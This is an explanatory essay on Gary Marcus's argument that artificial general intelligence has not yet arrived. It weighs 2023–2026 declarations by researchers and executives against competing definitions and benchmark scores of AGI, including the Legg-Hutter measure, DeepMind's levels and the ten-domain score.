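# Gary Marcus's case that artificial general intelligence has not arrived

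## What Gary Marcus claims and whom he answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with flexible competence across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Part of the dispute is how flexible it must be, and across how many tasks. Since 2023, engineers, executives and academics have announced that AGI is already here. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has repeatedly replied that it is not here yet and that the people announcing it have not shown that it is.

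Marcus worked on children's language before he turned to AI. He took his doctorate at MIT in 1993 under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and early on he studied why children say "breaked" and "goed", apparently applying the regular past-tense rule to irregular verbs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued against the idea that the mind is one largely undifferentiated neural network, and said that we also need symbols and rules to explain it. He has argued something similar about machines ever since. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He also founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016, and he ran Uber's AI work for a few months. He now makes most of his case in a newsletter, *Marcus on AI*.

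The dispute is about large language models (LLMs) and products built around them. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first adjust those numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented date in a biography. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as opening files and running code, whereas a plain chatbot gives one reply.

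A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during the test, and it can greatly affect the score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Astra got 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. Anyone who cites Astra's score therefore has to specify the harness.

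### Three claims

It is easy to flatten Marcus's position into "AI doesn't work". What he holds is more careful, and it comes in three parts:

1. AGI is possible and will probably come.
2. No present system has it.
3. The people who announce it have not met the burden of proof.

Marcus (2023) already made all of these points with the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, their reply to two Google researchers. They remark in passing that graphics chips may serve AGI "when it comes". They say that current machines fall short of the classical criteria, above all on reliability, and conclude that there is "zero justification for claiming that the current technology has achieved general intelligence".

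If some model on sale today really is AGI, Marcus is wrong on the point that matters most to the public, but two of his other claims still hold. AGI would be possible, as he says, because it would already exist. His complaint about the burden of proof would also remain valid, because it concerns what the people announcing AGI had shown when they spoke. Similarly, a doctor who glances at a patient across a waiting room and declares that he has malaria doesn't have enough evidence to be sure, and a colleague who tells her so is correct even if a blood test later confirms the diagnosis.

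A lack of proof that AGI is here also doesn't show that it isn't, just as a patient who hasn't had a blood test may still have malaria. Marcus's claim that no present system has AGI therefore needs a definition and some evidence, as the announcers' claim does. He offers both (his criteria come up in the next section). But some of his arguments support only the charge that the announcers' evidence is poor, while others support the bolder claim that AGI isn't here. The two are easy to confuse, and the 2023 reply sometimes moves from one to the other without distinguishing them.

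Marcus's claim that "no present system" is AGI also depends on when he makes it. In 2023 the phrase referred to GPT-4, and the systems available in December 2026 are much stronger. He could have been right then and be wrong now, so the claim has to be reassessed with each new model.

### The declarations

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google who had moved to Stanford, published the essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023. They argued that the leading models performed competently on tasks nobody had trained them for, and that people would one day see these models as "the first true examples of AGI", much as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

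The argument depends on the ENIAC comparison more than it seems to. ENIAC was slow and its vacuum tubes kept failing, yet it was a general-purpose computer. If AI is comparable, a system can be general and still get a lot wrong. Marcus and Davis reject the comparison because they consider reliability part of what AGI means, so a system that does everything only some of the time doesn't qualify. Much of the later dispute repeats this disagreement. Marcus and Davis add that Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term AGI, also thought the two writers had lowered the standard.

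As evidence that the models of 2023 fell short, Marcus and Davis listed tasks the models could not do reliably: count, multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess, and write a biography without making things up. The list was fair in 2023, but parts of it are now out of date. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been among the most famous open problems in mathematics for over a century and a half. It would be strange to rest a case on multiplication after that. The complaint about invented facts has to be checked separately against current systems.

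Two of their other arguments don't depend on the date, and neither is very strong. One is an analogy with graphics chips, which engineers developed for video games but which turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency. Nobody concludes from this that a graphics chip is generally intelligent, so a text predictor isn't generally intelligent just because it turns out to be good at many other things. It's true that usefulness beyond the original purpose is not enough. But a language model drafts the contract or answers the exam question itself, which a graphics chip doesn't do, so the model's versatility could at least count as evidence.

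The other argument is that if LLMs were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, but people working in robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. This test is too strict, because human beings are the standard example of general intelligence and we still use calculators. A narrow tool is often more efficient and accurate than a general mind.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the most important parts of AGI were already in place. Marcus and Davis's best point is that this is overconfident, because nobody can know it until AGI is built: "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route." They are right, and the same argument counts equally against anyone who is sure that today's methods *cannot* produce AGI. Marcus and Davis seem to see this, since they say only that a few paradigm shifts are "more likely" still to come.

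In 2025 the discussion turned to OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5. The economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI on the day of its release in April, and many people expected GPT-5, released in August, to settle the matter. Marcus had already said in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a February piece for *Fortune* (Marcus, 2025), that pure scaling, or making models larger and feeding them more data, had failed to produce AGI after an investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. When GPT-5 appeared, he repeated that more data helps only up to a point and that even much larger models don't fully understand the concepts they handle. Because his claim is about pure scaling, someone could accept it and still think that a model made in some other way had reached AGI.

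In 2026, declarations that AGI had arrived came faster and from people with more at stake. An essay in *Nature* in February made the academic case, and Marcus answered it with two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro. In the longer version of their answer, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse those who say AGI has arrived of confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

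Jensen Huang then made the claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode that Noqta (2026) dates to 23 March. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," he said, in the transcript that Lockwood excerpts. The test they were discussing was whether an AI system could build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang thought it possible, but added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent making a little app that a few billion people pay 50 cents for, after which the business disappears. TechSpot (2026) adds that he did not think an AI could run Nvidia.

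That is a strange test of general intelligence, since one lucky app that made money as a fad would pass it. Still, it was a rough definition, and Huang offered none the next time. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, pointed out that the term has no universally accepted definition and recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion from Huang's.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. Headlines quoted his closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era," but his earlier remarks were much more tentative. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) collects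 more of his hedges from a report in *The New Stack*. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

He was plainer in an interview about the release. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web reports that he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems generally smarter than humans, but AGI Society found that he specified no definition, test or threshold.

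Marcus replied the same day with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which calls the system "pretty impressive" and passes on reports that it is a genuine advance. He was pleased that Astra appeared to build explicit symbolic models of the games it was playing, an approach he had advocated for many years. But he thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, which he called "THE key question". He expected plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also denied that success on the games in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI benchmark proves AGI, a point ARC Prize had already made.

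Three days later, on Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote on X, this time without qualification, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would come online next. According to TechSpot, he had described the AGI milestone as senseless on an earnings call shortly before, and had said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

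### Corporate fiat

Marcus answered Huang within hours. A post by the market research company Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that the declaration was an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up as a test.

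Marcus was right about definitions and evidence. Huang named a model, a chip count and a conclusion in his post, but he didn't explain what Astra was supposed to have done to count as AGI, or what result would have shown that it didn't. A congratulatory post may not be the place for a definition, and Astra's test results were public, but someone still has to explain why those results amount to AGI. The organization behind the most impressive of them said that they didn't.

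Forrester, however, published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025, a year before Astra, and then scored the model against them. It concluded that "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages, had arrived, but only just. Marcus therefore can't object that Forrester gave no definition. He would have to argue that the definition is a bad one, and he could, because the lowest stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an odd thing to call general. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence with his ten tasks.

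Nvidia clearly has a financial interest in Huang's claim. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web, and the 400,000 chips in Huang's post are future sales. Roytburg notes that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day after the post. Huang's financial interest does not show that his claim is false.

What an interest does is weaken the speaker's word as evidence. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI. A neutral expert then announces that it is. You reckon that she would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule takes you from 20% to 80%:

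(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

If the announcement comes from someone who sells the chips, and who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, the same calculation gives about 27%. The announcement raises the probability only slightly, because you would probably have heard it either way, so you still have to look at the model. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence.

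The same goes for Marcus, a professional sceptic. His newsletter, books and public reputation all rest on the view that the industry oversells its products, and he has argued for decades that a rival approach would do better. If AGI arrived by a route he had dismissed, he would have something to lose by admitting it. He would quite likely say "not yet" whether or not it was true, so his saying it should change our minds about as little as Huang's post does.

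In November 2026 Marcus promoted an online commentator's claim to have found errors in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although the proof checker Lean had verified it. The supposed errors were harmless tautologies, and the proof stands. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Marcus had boosted a "crackpot claim". The episode is a reason to check claims that Marcus passes on, though it has no bearing on whether Astra or any other model is AGI.

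By the same reasoning, we learn more when people say things that don't suit them. Marcus's praise for Astra is better evidence than his doubts about it, and Brockman's admission that AGI is a fuzzy notion is better evidence than his welcome to the new era. In mid-September, after the BBC played him clips of Huang, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about AI's dangers, Marcus (2026) wrote of the three in *Sam Altman says trust me*, "None should be taken at their word," a rule he would have to accept for himself too.

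## What would count as artificial general intelligence

People can read the same test results for GPT-6 Astra and disagree about whether it is AGI because they define the term differently. Astra meets some definitions and fails others, and there is no way to tell whether it meets one of the most respected ones.

The term was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that people could use, as quoted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg came up with the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the book described AGI as having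 some self-understanding and self-control, and as able to learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was built. People still have much the same disagreement over whether to define AGI by the jobs it can do, as Gubrud did, or by its ability to learn, as Goertzel did.

### A formula with no pass mark

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any machine whatever. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that into a formula:

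Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
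- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas printing a random string of the same length takes a program about as long as the string itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a polynomial that gives 58 as the next number also fits the first four perfectly.

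The formula favours generalists. Suppose, for example, that there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and nothing in the others would score 0.125, while an agent that earned half the possible reward in all three would score about 0.44. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would score very low because it could only play chess.

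Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody can calculate K. Suppose a program could calculate K. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But the second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, and because it prints the string, the string's complexity would have to be below a billion bits. This contradiction means the first program can't exist. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. To be sure of having the shortest program, you would have to try all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Testers can still estimate Υ from a finite sample of environments, as Legg and Hutter suggest, but the estimate depends on the sample.

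Even an exact score for Astra wouldn't settle whether it is AGI, because the formula has no human threshold. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest, and an agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Legg and Hutter couldn't say where a human would score, since much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input, and they wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms. Astra must score far above Deep Blue, but Legg and Hutter didn't specify how high a system must score to count as AGI.

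Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Marcus among them, cite this paper as an original standard that present systems don't meet. It supports them on generality, but less well on reliability and on whether behaviour can establish intelligence. V is an average, so it scores an agent that earns 0.9 every time the same as one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, even though we'd trust the first more. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, didn't care how an agent worked internally if it performed well in a wide range of environments.

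### Marcus's wording and Legg's

In 2022, Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with "resourcefulness and reliability" that match or exceed those of human beings. He asked Legg for a definition at about the same time, and recalls that "there was no controversy back then".

In 2023, Legg wrote that AGI was not far off. He defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he took as a sign of progress. Marcus replied that Legg himself had moved the goalposts. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he said, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average person.

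Marcus's calculator comparison is about what we want from a tool, not what intelligence is. A brilliant mathematician who occasionally drops a digit would be too unreliable to use as a calculator. The comparison also sets a higher bar than Marcus's own definition, which requires only human-like reliability. He makes a better argument in the same post, that an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, "and have the wisdom to know the difference". This is a human standard, since a competent professional meets it most of the time, and a chatbot that makes up somebody's biography fails it.

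Legg's 2023 wording doesn't seem to retreat much from his earlier definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) report in *Position* that Legg and Goertzel had long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg co-wrote the paper, so he isn't neutral, but it cites his writing from 2008.

Astra comes close to meeting Legg's definition. But a typical person remembers on Friday what a colleague taught her on Monday, while Forrester notes that Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended. Memory of this kind is only one ability, but many ordinary tasks depend on it. To apply Marcus's definition, we would also need to know how often Astra fails, on what, and how that compares with people, and he never said how reliable people are.

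### Work, profit and paper

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Read literally, this excludes Astra, which is software, because much paid work is physical, such as nursing, building, cooking and driving. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. If only desk work counts, whether Astra qualifies depends on how much of that work it can do better than people and without supervision.

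Morris and colleagues have two complaints about economic definitions in general. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. And a system might be capable of a job that the law or public opinion prevents it from doing, so they would judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

For several years the definition of AGI also had legal consequences. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The two companies reportedly also adopted a financial test, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject such tests because the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent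 panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. By the time Brockman briefed reporters on Astra, declaring AGI had no effect under the contract and no panel had to verify the claim, so OpenAI risked much less by saying that AGI had arrived.

In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". He has since called it an "irrelevant marketing term", which is an odd description from the head of OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

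Whether AGI needs a body is a separate dispute. In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University set the standard as problems that can be solved on paper, while his NYU colleague Yann LeCun insisted on physical skills. Wilson's standard suits Astra better than most other standards do, because it includes proofs, contracts and computer code but excludes physical tasks such as making a bed.

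Wilson makes a good point that a person paralysed from the neck down doesn't lack general intelligence. But she still knows that an overfull cup will spill when lifted, and if LeCun is demanding that sort of knowledge, his demand is much harder to dismiss. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves out motor skills but includes a task of saying whether what happens in a video is physically possible. Marcus is a co-author of that paper, but one of the five tasks he proposed in 2022 was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot.

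### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought it was a mistake to define AGI by a single threshold. Their Levels of AGI framework rates a system by how well it performs and whether it is narrow or general. They also used these levels to classify other people's definitions.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Definitions that fit here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
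| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | |

Some of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which level a person means by AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that it had arrived. Morris and colleagues agreed that ChatGPT had reached level 1 but said that no public system had reached level 2.

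The word "skilled" makes the levels harder to reach than they look. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, they would have to compare its tax advice with that of tax advisers, and its Portuguese with that of Portuguese speakers. No one has learned most cognitive tasks, so no one matches the median skilled adult on most of them, and a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any human. Legg had complained about standards that most humans wouldn't meet, and he co-authored this one in the same year.

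The ladder is also lenient in one respect, because a system needs to reach the threshold only on *most* tasks. It could do very badly on a large minority of them and still qualify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the ladder for making generality all or nothing, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. They also propose five levels of generality.

Astra is arguably a Competent AGI, since it does better than the median skilled adult in writing, coding and mathematics. However, Morris and colleagues also count learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs, and they don't say whether a skill retained only for an afternoon is enough. They also provide no standard set of tasks, so assigning Astra a level is a judgement call.

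Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, tried to fix this in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, keep the tasks secret beforehand and have outsiders check the results. They would report the system's percentile among those adults for each faculty, without combining the ten into a total score.

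This standard is easier in that it compares systems with ordinary educated adults instead of people skilled at each task, but harder in that falling below the median on even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. Nobody can yet run the whole test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems.

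### Ten domains and a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues, with Marcus as one of 33 authors, scored real systems. They define an AGI as being at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they borrow from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One standard list in that tradition has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. The remaining ten domains are worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

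| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before. They retained almost nothing from one session to the next.

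The total can hide a zero like that. A system with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory scores 90, the same as a system with 9 out of 10 in every domain, although the first could never get to know a client or learn from last week's mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether we can call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

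Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the averaging. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, and Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (he starts from a slightly different total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

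We shouldn't read too much into the exact figures. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should make GPT-5's mean 0. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to avoid this. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the same GPT-5 scores would give a mean of about 10.

A human case also counts against the harshest averages. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. Putting his general intelligence at zero would be absurd. But he needed care for the rest of his life, and anyone judging whether an AI system can hold down a job should give its memory more weight than an ordinary average does.

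In August 2026, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra, and the paper on cognitive coevolution was still using the original scores in November. If Astra got zero for memory storage and full marks everywhere else, it would score 90, which isn't AGI by the letter of the definition.

Whether Astra deserves the zero depends on what counts as memory. OpenAI's harness for the ARC games improved Astra's memory, and many products let a model save notes and look them up later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without fixing it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. With a good note-taking tool, Astra might pass a memory test under Burnell's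 approach but fail under Hendrycks's.

People also interpreted the same total differently. Marcus took 57 out of 100 to mean that AGI hadn't arrived, while Adam Khoja, another co-author, took it to mean that we were "already halfway to AGI" and that ordinary research would cover most of the rest. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. They can both be right, since AGI could be close without having arrived.

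### Who moved the goalposts

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse others of changing the standard for AGI after seeing the results, both by treating benchmark scores as general intelligence and by redefining AGI in economic terms.

The second accusation is weak as a general charge. Gubrud was already writing about industrial and military work in 1997, and OpenAI's charter, which predates the first successful chatbots, sets a standard near the top of DeepMind's ladder. Standards that high are unlikely to have been chosen to make AGI easy to declare. The accusation fits the $100 billion profit test and Huang's billion-dollar app much better, because a narrow product could pass either test.

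Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that researchers used to redraw the boundary of AGI after each advance, as they did with chess and Go, so that machines still fell short. Now the leading companies are trying to erase that boundary. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI today really mean superintelligence. He distinguishes generality from skill. For example, he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow despite its superhuman skill. He therefore counts Astra as AGI, along with much weaker models that came before it.

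Joscha Bach, another pioneer of AGI research, has a stricter standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would learn and reason better. Legg and Hutter had argued in 2007 that a system's size and the resources it needs to run shouldn't count against it, since we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But they did think that how quickly an agent learns from experience mattered, so their argument doesn't answer Bach's complaint about how much the models have to read.

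Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because the AGI definition he helped write is based on a well-educated adult, while the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage are harder. Marcus can reply that his bar was always high. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, he proposed five tasks. He says ordinary untrained people could do three of them but not the other two, which were to write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and to turn mathematical proofs into symbolic form. But Forrester is right about what he did later. By 2025 he had signed a definition that didn't include such feats, yet when Huang declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus used the harder list.

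Forrester's own verdict has problems too. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously and "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Yet its first stage of AGI is limited to a single domain and closely supervised, which contradicts both parts of that definition. Forrester also says Astra barely meets two of its three criteria, building tools and learning. It calls the third, collaboration, "the thin leg", because current models can clarify a user's goals only unreliably. Forrester did at least publish its standard before applying it.

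Marcus could have done the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, gives the ten-domain definition credit because psychologists had settled on its structure beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the domains in which a system does badly. It also points out that breadth here means covering many domains, not coping with unfamiliar conditions. That difference matters for Marcus, whose own definition rests on flexibility and reliability. In the ten-domain version he signed, adapting to unstated rules is worth 1 point out of 100 and avoiding hallucinations is worth 4, so a system that constantly made things up could still score 96, which is short of AGI but looks very close. Still, the test was nearly a year old when Huang posted, and Marcus had agreed to it before anyone knew how Astra would do, so scoring Astra on it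 would have been a better answer than the bet.

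## The case that AGI is already here, and Marcus's reply

The most careful argument that AGI has arrived is "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", published in *Nature* in February 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Unlike Huang and Brockman, the four weren't announcing a product. They spent a year discussing the question, according to Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California.

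### The argument

Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Individual human beings have general intelligence.
2. Having general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and ordinary people set the standard for "enough".
3. We judge whether a person has it from what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Judged in this way, current LLMs have enough breadth and depth.
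5. Nothing that LLMs lack, such as a body or goals of their own, is necessary for general intelligence.

If all five are true, current LLMs have general intelligence.

Some researchers think that even human intelligence is a bundle of specialized skills. Chen and colleagues set this view aside, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen's summary, which Johnson quotes, is therefore conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Marcus can't object to the premise that people have general intelligence, because he also measures AGI against people.

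Salvaggio (2026) quotes the essay's definitions in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in them, "not merely superficial engagement". Chen and colleagues don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human being has either. They also don't require a system to work like a brain or outperform people. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary, but we don't need one to see that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

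Johnson describes their evidence as three tiers. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they claimed only the two lower tiers for LLMs, but thought these were enough for AGI, since hardly any human reaches the top one.

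Comparing LLMs with individual people is fair up to a point. A judge who can't do calculus is still intelligent, so lacking one specialist skill shouldn't disqualify a model. But although people lack different skills, nearly all of them share a core of abilities, including lasting memory. A model without lasting memory therefore lacks something almost everybody has, and the fact that nobody can do everything is a poor excuse for that.

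*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that Chen and colleagues shift from general intelligence to AGI, a term many people now use for something more demanding. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence by anyone's account but falls well short of the well-educated adult in the definition that Marcus signed. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still deny that AGI, by that definition, has arrived.

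Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a somewhat different argument in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* listed five ways in which the models of the time were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they used, and their "instructability". Instructability matters most. A user can describe a new task to a model, or show it a few examples, and the model will attempt the task without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of a request for "equiantonyms", which the user defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A chess program can't do this, because its designers fixed its task in advance. In-context learning is better evidence of generality than many exam results, since it extends to tasks that nobody has listed.

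They also divided critics into two groups. Empirical critics predict that systems built in the present way will fail at something, while prescriptive critics say that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, however well it performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism and think that anyone who still isn't satisfied when a system passes a test should improve the test. Marcus and his colleagues make both kinds of criticism, and the empirical kind is much stronger.

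### What intelligence can do without

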